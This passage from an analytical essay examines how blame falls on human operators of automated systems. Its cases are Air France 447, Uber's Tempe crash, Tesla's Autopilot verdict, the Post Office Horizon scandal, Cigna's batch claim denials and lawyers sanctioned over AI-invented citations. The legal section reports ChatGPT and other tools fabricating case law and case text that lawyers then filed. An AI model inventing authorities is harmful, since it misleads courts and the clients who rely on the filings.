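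Before that, the stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the pilots never referred to it. The captain returned to the cockpit but could not work out what was happening either. Shortly before the crash, one pilot said, "we don't understand anything we've tried everything". The plane hit the ocean about four and a half minutes after the probes iced over, killing everyone on board.

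When the French air accident investigators, the BEA, presented their *Final Report* (2012), they listed the causes in order: the probes were blocked, the autopilot disconnected, control inputs destabilised the plane, and the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for handling it. According to Elish, the investigators also named training and the feedback the aircraft gave its pilots.

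They also found, as AVweb recounts, that Airbus and Air France already knew the probes had deficiencies. Work to replace them had begun on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash, but had not yet reached this aircraft. The European regulator had studied earlier icing incidents, confirmed that they were serious, and decided not to make replacement compulsory.

Most of this appeared late in the American news stories. CNN's headline said the pilots had failed to react swiftly, and its story repeated the investigators' phrase that the crew had suffered a "total loss of cognitive control". The story didn't mention until its second half that Airbus had known about the probes. By contrast, Flying's *The Final Chapter*, written for people who fly, associated almost every event in the sequence with "crew training and expectations", and an airline is responsible for at least the training.

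The crew are a hard case by the standards of Lind's office. They had working controls and information that Lind lacked, since a loud alarm was warning them that the plane had stalled. But the two copilots had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where pilots spend more time monitoring than steering, and when the autopilot disconnected, they faced a situation that modern pilots almost never have to handle manually. Elish concludes that they had enough information to react but that the system had left them unprepared to use it. Whether that excuses them depends on why they were unprepared, which was a central question at an eight-week appeal trial in Paris in late 2025.

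### The French courts

Because the crew had died, the criminal case concerned only Air France and Airbus, which both denied involuntary manslaughter and blamed pilot error. A Paris court acquitted them in April 2023, accepting that they had made mistakes but finding no proof that these had caused the crash. The prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but they later appealed. As Bir reports in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (2026), the acquittal still left the companies liable to pay compensation, and by November 2025 the prosecutors were asking the appeal judges to convict.

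On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the 2009 crash. ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes its finding that the companies were "solely and entirely responsible". The judges held that Airbus had underestimated the problems with the sensors and failed to inform airlines' crews properly, and that Air France had failed to train its pilots for such an emergency or inform them adequately. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots had acted, and said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them".

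Both courts found that the companies had made mistakes, but they disagreed, mainly, about whether those mistakes had caused the deaths. The appeal judges thought that the crew's actions were part of a sequence the companies had helped to set in motion, so those actions did not break the link between the companies' mistakes and the deaths.

"Solely and entirely" is surprising because the court did not rule out that the pilots had made errors. The phrase makes more sense if the pilots helped to cause the crash but had an excuse. In the Stanford encyclopedia's example, John is to blame for pressing the wrong button because he threw away the manual. On the court's account, nobody had given the pilots an adequate manual for this emergency. Their ignorance was the fault of their employer and the manufacturer, so those two companies were to blame for the crash.

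Even so, the ruling, which came seventeen years after the crash, nearly reversed the headlines of 2012. The court fined each company only €225,000, the legal maximum. According to dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026), Air France-KLM's shares were up about 9 per cent that day, presumably for other reasons. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, so the convictions are not final. That court considers only points of law, however, so an appeal is unlikely to reopen the question of what the pilots did.

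### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane road at a place with no crossing. Uber employed a safety driver to prevent such collisions, but the driver, who was alone in the car, did not brake until after the impact.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera pointed at the driver.

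| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The driver looks down towards the bottom of the centre console. |
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead. The software classifies her as a vehicle, outside the car's path. |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and predicts that she will stay where she is. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches back and forth between vehicle and unknown object. The predicted path switches too, between standing still and driving along the next lane. |
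| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will ride along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | The software classifies her as an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | The software classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. It is too late to steer around her, and the software holds back from braking for one second. |
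| About 1 | The driver looks up. |
| 0.2 | The second ends. An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown from about 40 mph. |
| 0.02 | The driver turns the steering wheel. |
| 0.7 after impact | The driver brakes. |

The car detected the woman in good time but failed to predict her path. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as something that had just appeared, although she had been walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber's drivers told investigators that they routinely saw people do this.

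Uber built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard, or the driver time to take over, but no alarm told the driver that it had begun. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if braking within its limits could avoid the collision altogether, which was no longer possible. Uber had not designed it to brake hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

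The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, varying the woman's walking speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in that result, and its model assumed ideal sensors. Uber and Volvo solved both the radar interference and the braking conflict before testing resumed in December 2018.

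The driver's phone was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that controlled the system, but its records showed no such activity. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. A police officer who later drove the same car slowly along the road at night could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her less hard.

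### Who the state prosecuted

Elish recounts that within days the police released video of the driver looking down and then gasping, which television channels played repeatedly. The Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not turn out to be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. The investigators published their preliminary account of the software two months after the crash, when many people had already made up their minds.

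In 2019 prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, saying they saw no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The driver was the only person to face criminal charges over the crash. She was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and received three years' probation.

One could object that she deserved the blame. Elish's concept is about people with little control, but this woman had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear view of the road. Uber had trained her for three weeks, including exercises with motorised dummies as pedestrians, and forbade her to use a phone while driving, on pain of dismissal. She could have known that something was wrong by looking up, and could very probably have prevented the crash. She seems to meet both conditions for blame, which the crew of Air France 447 arguably did not. The NTSB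 gave her distraction as the probable cause of the crash.

All of this is true, and a defender of the concept should not try to explain it away. She was at fault, but the same investigators also found a good deal of fault elsewhere.

Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on the system. It then gave both jobs to a single person, partly to run more cars. A second person might have seen the pedestrian or noticed the driver watching television. Uber had a camera pointed at every driver but rarely looked at the recordings. Its few checks, usually made after somebody had reported a problem, caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed the recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash. Uber's self-driving division also had no dedicated safety manager and no formal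 safety plan.

The investigators wrote that prolonged distraction is "a typical effect of automation complacency", the habit of trusting a machine because it has always worked before. The driver had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. That doesn't excuse her, since everyone knows not to watch television at the wheel, but Uber should have expected some of its drivers to do what she did. Before the crash it had very little in place to stop them.

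The pedestrian in Tempe would probably have lived if the driver had been watching the road, or if Uber had kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In a simulation that Uber ran with its own later software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Several people could each have prevented the death, so the driver's failure to do so doesn't settle what the others are responsible for. As Baum and colleagues put it, responsibility is not a pie, and the driver's guilt did not reduce Uber's.

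Elish's term "moral crumple zone" therefore only partly fits the Tempe driver. She was rightly blamed for watching her phone, but the criminal case put the rest of the failure on her record too. That fits laboratory findings that people blame a human driver more than the car when both make mistakes.

In fairness to the prosecutors, they have to prove a specific crime against a specific defendant, and the contributing factors the NTSB listed are not necessarily crimes. By regulation the agency does not assign blame, and a company can run a careless operation without committing an offence. The decision not to charge Uber may have been correct in law, but it did not establish that the company had done nothing wrong. A reader who knows only that the driver pleaded guilty and the company was never charged could easily think it did. The Paris judges, applying French law, did convict two companies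 for failures of training and information, which suggests that criminal courts need not limit blame to the nearest human.

### A jury that divided the fault

Civil courts can go further and put numbers on each party's share, as a Florida jury did in a case involving Tesla.

Tesla has always told drivers that they remain responsible when its Autopilot system is steering. In 2015, Elish notes, the company proposed that drivers "sign off" on an automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. Her earlier Slate article, *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), describes a Tesla that drove into a parked van on a European motorway after the car it was following swerved out of the way. The driver had expected the Tesla to brake, as it normally did. Tesla responded to crashes of this kind by saying that it had warned drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

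In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in the Florida Keys when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on the electric-car site Electrek, reports that in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, leaving the larger share with McGee. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

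McGee was at least as careless as the driver in Tempe, and the jury gave him most of the fault, but it also held Tesla partly responsible. The victims' side argues, as Curley reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026), that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car had contributed to the crash. If Tesla did mislead him, it helped cause his ignorance, which is close to what the Paris judges held against Airbus.

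The percentages have to add up to 100 because they are used to divide the compensation, but two people can both be fully to blame for the same death. They also don't determine everything each side owes. Tesla had the smaller share of the fault, yet it owes $200 million on top of its share of the compensation because the jury awarded punitive damages against it alone. Still, a verdict of this kind puts the company's fault and the driver's in the same public record, which the Tempe prosecution never did.

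Tesla has asked the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, to throw out the verdict, and was still pressing the case in November 2026. According to Curley in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026), the company argues that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the collision. *Unsafe at any AUC* notes that the car industry also used to blame crashes on reckless drivers, and that Ralph Nader wrote *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965 to attack that view.

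Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has also asked the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that such large punitive awards discourage useful innovation. Failing that, they want the court to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or roughly $130 million. The limit would reduce what Tesla pays but would not change how the jury divided the fault.

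## Subpostmasters who certified the Horizon computer's accounts

Subpostmasters run local post offices in Britain, often inside a shop of their own. Unlike the Air France pilots and the driver in Tempe, they had to sign for what the computer produced, certifying accounts from a system called Horizon at the end of each trading period. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from them and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. The Tempe driver could have seen the danger by looking up, but a subpostmaster could check carefully and still not find out what was wrong.

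Subpostmasters are agents of the Post Office, a state-owned company, rather than its employees. The Post Office began installing Horizon in about September 1999 and required its branches, which number more than 11,000, to use it. The supplier was ICL, a British computer company that Fujitsu already owned and later renamed. About 550 people, most of them subpostmasters, later sued the Post Office together. In *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"*, Fraser (2019), the judge in charge of their case, described in detail how a branch closed its accounts.

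### Closing a trading period

A trading period lasted four or five weeks. Horizon recorded the branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have, and the subpostmaster counted what was actually there. Post Office's *Balancing With Horizon* (2000), a manual for branches, told staff to compare the two and, once they were happy with the figures, to "roll over" into the next period.

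If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall. The Post Office could also send a branch a *transaction correction*, a change to its accounts that might relate to a much earlier period and might leave the branch owing money.

To deal with either, the subpostmaster had to press a button marked "accept now" before she could choose between paying in cash, paying by cheque, and "settling centrally". Settling centrally meant accepting the loss unless she also followed a separate dispute process, as Winn explained to subpostmasters on the Post Office's behalf in *Accepting or disputing losses or gains in branch*, although the name sounds like a way of referring the problem to head office. Horizon moved the sum to a customer account in the subpostmaster's name, and the Post Office sent her an invoice.

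To dispute a figure, a subpostmaster phoned a helpline. Horizon had no button for disputes, and the call did not change the accounts. Fraser wrote that if a subpostmaster disputed £3,000, her statement for the period would look exactly the same as one she fully agreed with.

A subpostmaster could refuse to press "accept now", but then she couldn't move into the next trading period. One of the Post Office's own internal documents acknowledged that closing a trading period on Horizon left a branch no choice but to accept any transaction correction. Post Office's *Screenshots of trading period end process* (2024) shows a training terminal that, in July 2024, still offered a choice between settling the amount and cancelling the rollover to the next period. Once she had accepted everything, she completed a Branch Trading Statement, which went into the branch's files as her account of the period.

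It took a trial to establish all this. At first the Post Office presented its case as though subpostmasters freely agreed their statements and left out disputed sums. One of its managers, who had recommended suspending one of the claimants, told the court that he had not known about the "accept now" button. When the hearings ended in December 2018, the two sides' lawyers drew flow charts of the process and argued about what they should show. Freeths' *Transaction Corrections and Branch Trading Statement Flowcharts* (2018), a letter from the claimants' solicitors, struck out a line implying that Horizon showed the evidence behind each correction, because witnesses had said that this evidence was sometimes missing or unclear. Womble Bond Dickinson's *Post Office Group Litigation* (2018), from the Post Office's solicitors, agreed the chart of the Branch Trading Statement. Fraser attached that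 chart to his judgment and concluded that the Post Office now effectively agreed that subpostmasters had to accept figures they disputed.

### What a signed statement proved

The Post Office relied on the law of agency. An agent who handles money for someone else has to account for it, and his account normally binds him unless he can prove it contains a mistake. This rule is usually sensible. If a letting agent reports collecting £900 in rent and later says it was £800, the landlord can fairly expect him to explain, because he wrote the report and has the receipts. The Post Office wanted to treat Branch Trading Statements the same way. If a statement showed that a subpostmaster owed £5,000, she had to pay it unless she could show what had gone wrong.

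Fraser held that the rule did not apply. The letting agent draws up his own account, but the Post Office's contracts required subpostmasters to draw up theirs on Horizon, in a form that included sums they disputed. So if a subpostmaster had reported a problem to the helpline during the period a statement covered, that statement was not a *settled account*, meaning one that both sides have agreed and courts will not normally reopen. The Post Office did not treat the statements as final either, since it kept issuing corrections long after the periods had closed.

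He also thought the rule required the impossible. Before Horizon, a subpostmaster with a shortfall could go back through paper records. With Horizon, she typically discovered the shortfall at the end of the accounting period and could not tell which day or product had caused it.

A shortfall is the difference between the cash that should be in the branch according to Horizon and the cash that is there. The subpostmaster could vouch for the cash in the branch because she had counted it, but she had no independent way to check Horizon's figure. Her signature covered both numbers, and the Post Office used it as evidence for Horizon's figure.

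The Post Office also argued that a disputed sum was removed from the branch's account and that the subpostmaster could still challenge it. Fraser found that the sum was not removed. A Post Office witness had accepted that the Post Office continued to treat such sums as debts.

His ruling protects subpostmasters who contacted the helpline, in whatever words, but does less for those who signed and told nobody. One subpostmaster, Mrs Stubbs, had rung many times about the same shortfall before somebody asked her whether she wanted to report "a dispute". The older contract gave those who stayed silent some protection, because it made them responsible only for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, or by their assistants. A new contract in 2011 made subpostmasters liable for almost any loss, whatever its cause, but Fraser found that clause unreasonable and said that the Post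 Office could not rely on it. Even under the new clause, the Post Office would have had to show that it had really lost money, and a shortfall produced by a software bug is not a real loss.

In the Post Office's *Draft Grounds of Appeal* (2019), its lawyers complained that it could no longer rely on the truth of monthly statements from 11,000 branches, which held £643 million of its cash. The objection has some force, because an organisation with that much money in other people's shops needs somebody in each shop to count it and report honestly. But the Post Office could have kept the count and dropped the assumption that Horizon's figure was correct. The lawyers' claim that the contracts had worked perfectly well for 99 per cent of the 35,000 or so subpostmasters who had held them is no longer credible. The compensation schemes now have about 10,000 eligible claimants, though some of them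 were not subpostmasters.

### Lee Castleton's accounts

Lee Castleton ran the Marine Drive branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire. In early 2004, his weekly accounts began to show losses he could not explain. He contacted the Horizon helpdesk several times. In late February the problem reached Anne Chambers, a system specialist at Fujitsu, who concluded that there was no evidence of any fault. By 23 March the apparent shortfall was £25,758.75. The Post Office audited the branch, suspended him, ended his appointment and sued him for the money.

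Castleton represented himself in court. He admitted signing off and submitting the weekly accounts, but argued that the losses in them were not real and came from Horizon. He wanted to present evidence from other subpostmasters who had complained about the system. The judge accepted that there had been a few complaints, but refused to hear the details because that would have meant "a trial within a trial".

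In 2007 the judge found for the Post Office. Castleton accepted that his entries and the arithmetic were right, and the judge held that the system's logic was correct, so he concluded that Horizon must have been working properly and £22,963.34 was really missing. Castleton's honesty about his entries counted against him, although a careful man would have typed in the right numbers whether or not the system was faulty. The judge's argument depended on the claim that the system was sound, and the main evidence for that came from an employee of the company that supplied it.

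Twelve years later, Fraser was asked to follow this decision and refused. As far as he could tell, nobody had explained to the earlier judge that Horizon had no separate way to dispute an item.

Computer Weekly reported in May 2009 that, as a result, Castleton could not get a mortgage or a bank account and was working more than 100 hours a week as an electrician to support his wife and two children. The article appears in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *OPUS 2 export of documents relating to Horizon issues*.

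Petra Lind, the housing-benefit official, signed a wrongful refusal because nothing on her screen showed that it was wrong. Castleton, by contrast, thought the figures were wrong and said so to the people he was supposed to tell. But he had no way to prove it, and he could not keep trading without signing them.

A subpostmaster had even fewer options if she was already repaying earlier shortfalls. Mrs Stockdale, one of the six lead claimants in the group case, was doing so in instalments when the Post Office told her in writing that she could not settle any more sums centrally. It suspended her in 2016 and accused her of false accounting at the trial.

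The Post Office maintained that a fair number of subpostmasters had knowingly submitted false accounts, and some may well have. A subpostmaster in Stockdale's position who disputed a new shortfall could pay money she didn't think she owed, stop trading, or report cash she didn't have. The last is a lie, and she would be partly at fault for telling it. But if the shortfall was a computer error, she was lying to hide a debt that did not exist, and the Post Office had left her few honest alternatives.

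### How many people, and who knew

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found in the first volume of its final report that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people and that the Post Office had wrongly held many thousands liable for losses that never happened. The Post Office itself brought the prosecutions in England and Wales, between 2000 and 2013. Public prosecutors brought them in Scotland and Northern Ireland, in some cases after 2013. Probably about 7.5 per cent of the defendants were acquitted, but the Inquiry says that prosecution was disastrous for them too.

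Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the Inquiry, thinks it is almost impossible to establish how many people suffered. The Post Office pursued some for tens of pounds. Others went to prison, became seriously ill or went bankrupt. Some died before the courts overturned their convictions, and some reportedly took their own lives.

According to the Inquiry, some Fujitsu employees discovered before the rollout that Horizon could show false losses. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known this too, yet for practical purposes the company maintained the fiction that the data was always accurate. So some people met the knowledge condition for responsibility, and some of them had far more power than any subpostmaster to stop the harm. The case was therefore a fairly pure moral crumple zone rather than a responsibility gap, because the subpostmasters who signed the accounts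 took the blame while others could have deserved it.

### Executives and Fujitsu

It is still not official who those individuals were, because Williams left that evidence for the remaining five volumes of his report. In his July 2026 *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026), he wrote that he was still "some months away" from finishing and would publish all five together. He had sent warning letters to the people and organisations he criticises in Volumes 2 and 3, and expected to send those for the other three over the following months. By law, he must tell them the substance of each criticism and consider their replies before he publishes.

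That is a good rule, but the subpostmasters had nothing like it. Fraser found that when the Post Office suspended them, it denied them all access to their records, which made it hard for them to answer the case against them.

The Inquiry has no power to rule on criminal or civil liability. The police can investigate, but they are waiting for the full report before they recommend any charges, according to *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), a post on the journalist's blog Post Office Scandal. They have also warned that unless they can nearly double the number of investigators, there will be no prosecutions for another five years, which would be more than 25 years after Castleton lost his branch.

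Fujitsu was not a party to the group case, so Fraser made no order against it. In Volume 1, the Inquiry blamed both Fujitsu and the Post Office for "wholly unacceptable behaviour", and asked them and the government to report on a programme of restorative justice by the end of October 2025. So far, the main form of accountability has been compensation, through schemes that the Post Office and the government run.

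### Why a simple machine was enough

Horizon was an ordinary program that did not learn, and its makers could read and correct it, so Matthias's premise that nobody can predict a learning machine does not apply. Subpostmasters could not see its faults from the counter, but the faults were not beyond human understanding.

The way the Post Office used Horizon put the blame on subpostmasters. Their contract made them responsible for losses, and the Post Office presumed that Horizon was right, so it treated any shortfall on the screen as a loss. The screen gave subpostmasters no way to dispute a shortfall, so anyone who wanted to keep trading had to sign a document that seemed to confirm it.

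The missing option was probably the easiest of these to fix. A later Post Office plan replaces "settle centrally" with "review or dispute", which moves the sum into a central holding account until someone pays, corrects or investigates it. If Horizon had offered this from the start, a Branch Trading Statement would at least have shown which figures a subpostmaster accepted and which she didn't. Head office would also have had a running count of disputed figures in every branch. The claimants say that the Post Office told them they were the only ones having trouble, and such a count would have made that hard to say. Gaube and colleagues think people need this kind of information for systemic oversight.

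But a dispute button would not have helped much while the Post Office presumed the computer was right. In November 2000 an employee who had visited Mrs Stubbs's branch reported that her balances were a mess, that she had almost always balanced before Horizon arrived, and that the system had restarted some 25 times in one day. He told colleagues the problem was "Horizon related". They had said she needed to prove Horizon was causing the power failures in her office, though by then they accepted that the installation seemed to be the cause. The Post Office later suspended her and locked her out of the branch, where she had 27 years' experience.

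## Doctors who approved insurance denials and lawyers who signed AI-written filings

Doctors who review insurance claims and lawyers who file briefs are usually in a stronger position than Lee Castleton, who counted his cash and reported the losses but still could not prove that Horizon was wrong. They have professional training and a licence they can lose, and they can often find the evidence that would expose a mistake with a few clicks. This makes it harder for them to plead ignorance when they sign off on a machine's work without looking at it, though some have a better excuse than others.

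### Fifty denials in ten seconds

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test because his doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing the pain in his bones. The test confirmed the deficiency. Cigna, the insurer that managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was "not medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, had signed the denial letter. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in 2023 that she had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

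ProPublica and its partner, The Capitol Forum, learned how the process worked from internal Cigna records and former employees. Cigna had a list, called PxDx for "procedure-to-diagnosis", of tests and procedures and the diagnoses it accepted as a reason for each. A computer compared each claim with the list and marked the mismatches for denial. A medical director then signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing fifty took about ten seconds.

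In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about seventy full-time doctors over the two months.

Ordinary review would not have been worth the cost to Cigna, at least for claims this small. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which passes through a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the company had paid many of the cheaper bills. In 2014 Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after its officials estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the saving depended on not doing one.

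Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to pay routine claims faster. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, it also said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, and that the review comes after treatment, so patients do not lose care. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". It may be right, since PxDx seems to be little more than a lookup table, but a patient whose doctor never read the claim has the same complaint either way.

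A better defence is that medical judgement went into making the list. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it already had a right to refuse. Thinking a rule through once and then applying it to everyone is fine in principle, but a list of codes leaves out much of what a doctor would want to know. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims they received lacked even the patient's race and gender. If Cigna denied claims by rule, it should also have stated that in the letter, instead of including the signature of a doctor who appeared to have considered the case.

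Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided in his favour and Cigna paid. So a doctor who does look at a case can still get it wrong, but van Terheyden was able to take his case to another reviewer. Few patients appeal at all. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal a PxDx denial, and PBS News Hour (2023) cites federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of the 49 million denials that insurers issued in 2021.

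### The case against Cigna and the new state laws

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and there is a parallel class action in Connecticut. Neither suit names a doctor as a defendant.

Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The company argued that it had kept this promise because medical directors used the PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that the plan's wording plainly did not let an algorithm make the decision just because a doctor "pushes the button" afterwards. He added that, on the patients' account, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot even oversee the algorithm.

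This was only a partial win for the patients. Drozd dismissed all their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatments. He also found that three of the six could not sue over PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer had sworn that the system never handled their claims and they produced no contrary evidence. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is still named. The main surviving claim is that Cigna breached its duty to plan members by leaving the decision to PxDx. As Courthouse News notes, a judge at this stage asks only whether the claim is plausible, so no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

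In August 2026, lawyers for the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents (Morbey and Nicholson, *Joint Stipulation*, 2026). They proposed that the argument over whether the patients can sue on behalf of a larger class should run until March 2027. The trial date is 30 November 2027.

State legislatures have moved faster. California already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary, and Drozd relied on that rule. The state's newer law, SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on those grounds and requires the professional to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article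 produced by the company CureIS Healthcare, explains that the Arizona law requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. The article compares the signature at the end of a long review queue to an autopen.

Under laws like these, Cigna could hardly argue that pressing the button is enough. But a doctor can comply only if she has time. The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter would have had about ten seconds per claim even if she had spent the whole month on nothing else. An insurer that takes the law seriously has to hire more doctors or pay more of the claims. (Federal law on employee benefits also overrides many state rules, so state laws of this kind don't protect everyone with insurance through an employer.)

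### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a long-standing rule in American federal courts, a lawyer must sign every paper she files, as must anyone who appears without a lawyer. By filing it, she certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that, to the best of her knowledge, its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it. If the certification is false, the court can penalise her, and normally her firm as well.

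The best-known AI case under this rule is Mata v. Avianca, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. His lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to search for precedents, and it invented several. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, without reading the cases. Avianca's lawyers told the judge they couldn't find the cases. When the judge asked for copies, Schwartz and LoDuca submitted text that ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes his finding of bad faith, based on "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court".

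Schwartz said he hadn't known that ChatGPT could invent cases. That was believable in early 2023, and it partly excuses him. LoDuca's fault had little to do with AI. He signed a brief without reading the cases it cited, which would have been just as careless if a trainee had made them up.

Three years later, the same thing happened to Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms on Wall Street. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that on 9 April 2026 the firm filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case with several inaccurate citations and misquotations of the Bankruptcy Code. Some of the authorities were fabricated, according to Wilbur (2026) in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. Opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner raised the errors.

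Andrew Dietderich, who co-chairs Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring practice, apologised to the judge on 18 April. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that he admitted the firm had not followed its own protocols. *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) notes that a second review also failed. The false citations reached the judge even though the firm had written policies, compulsory training and more than one round of checking.

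### Who pays for a false citation

Judges have mostly not objected to lawyers using AI. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case, Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, in which Judge Failla said she did not oppose AI in legal research but had to act when a lawyer repeatedly refused to verify his filings. He put his first brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases in it did not exist. When she ordered him to explain, his reply contained another false citation, and while that matter was pending he filed a further brief with one more.

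A court that raises sanctions on its own initiative has to find bad faith, as Failla did here. An honest mistake is not enough, so the legal standard is fairly close to the knowledge condition. She found that the lawyer either knew his citations were unsound or had deliberately avoided finding out. She said that even by his own account, he had broken Rule 11 by submitting cases he hadn't read.

In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost the case without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 of the other side's fees and costs. The default judgment is a severe penalty for the client, who presumably didn't know what was in the brief. The usual justification is that a lawyer acts as the client's agent, and the client can sue the lawyer afterwards. But the client still lost the case because of an error that only the lawyer who signed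 the brief was in a position to catch.

Lawyers can also try to blame someone junior. Vaquill AI describes a Colorado lawyer, Crabill, who discovered the problem in his own filing before the hearing, didn't tell the court, and then falsely blamed a legal intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) recounts another New York case, in which a lawyer let other people use his electronic login to file papers that he hadn't written, reviewed or authorised. The court held that he couldn't delegate his duties under Rule 11. Signatories are supposed to remain responsible for what they sign, even when a trainee or a chatbot has helped them.

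It is less clear whether the firm should share the penalty. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. When he learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. That seems fair if the firm made sure people followed its policy. But Sullivan & Cromwell had a policy too, so having one is weak evidence that a firm took care.

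### Have the sanctions worked?

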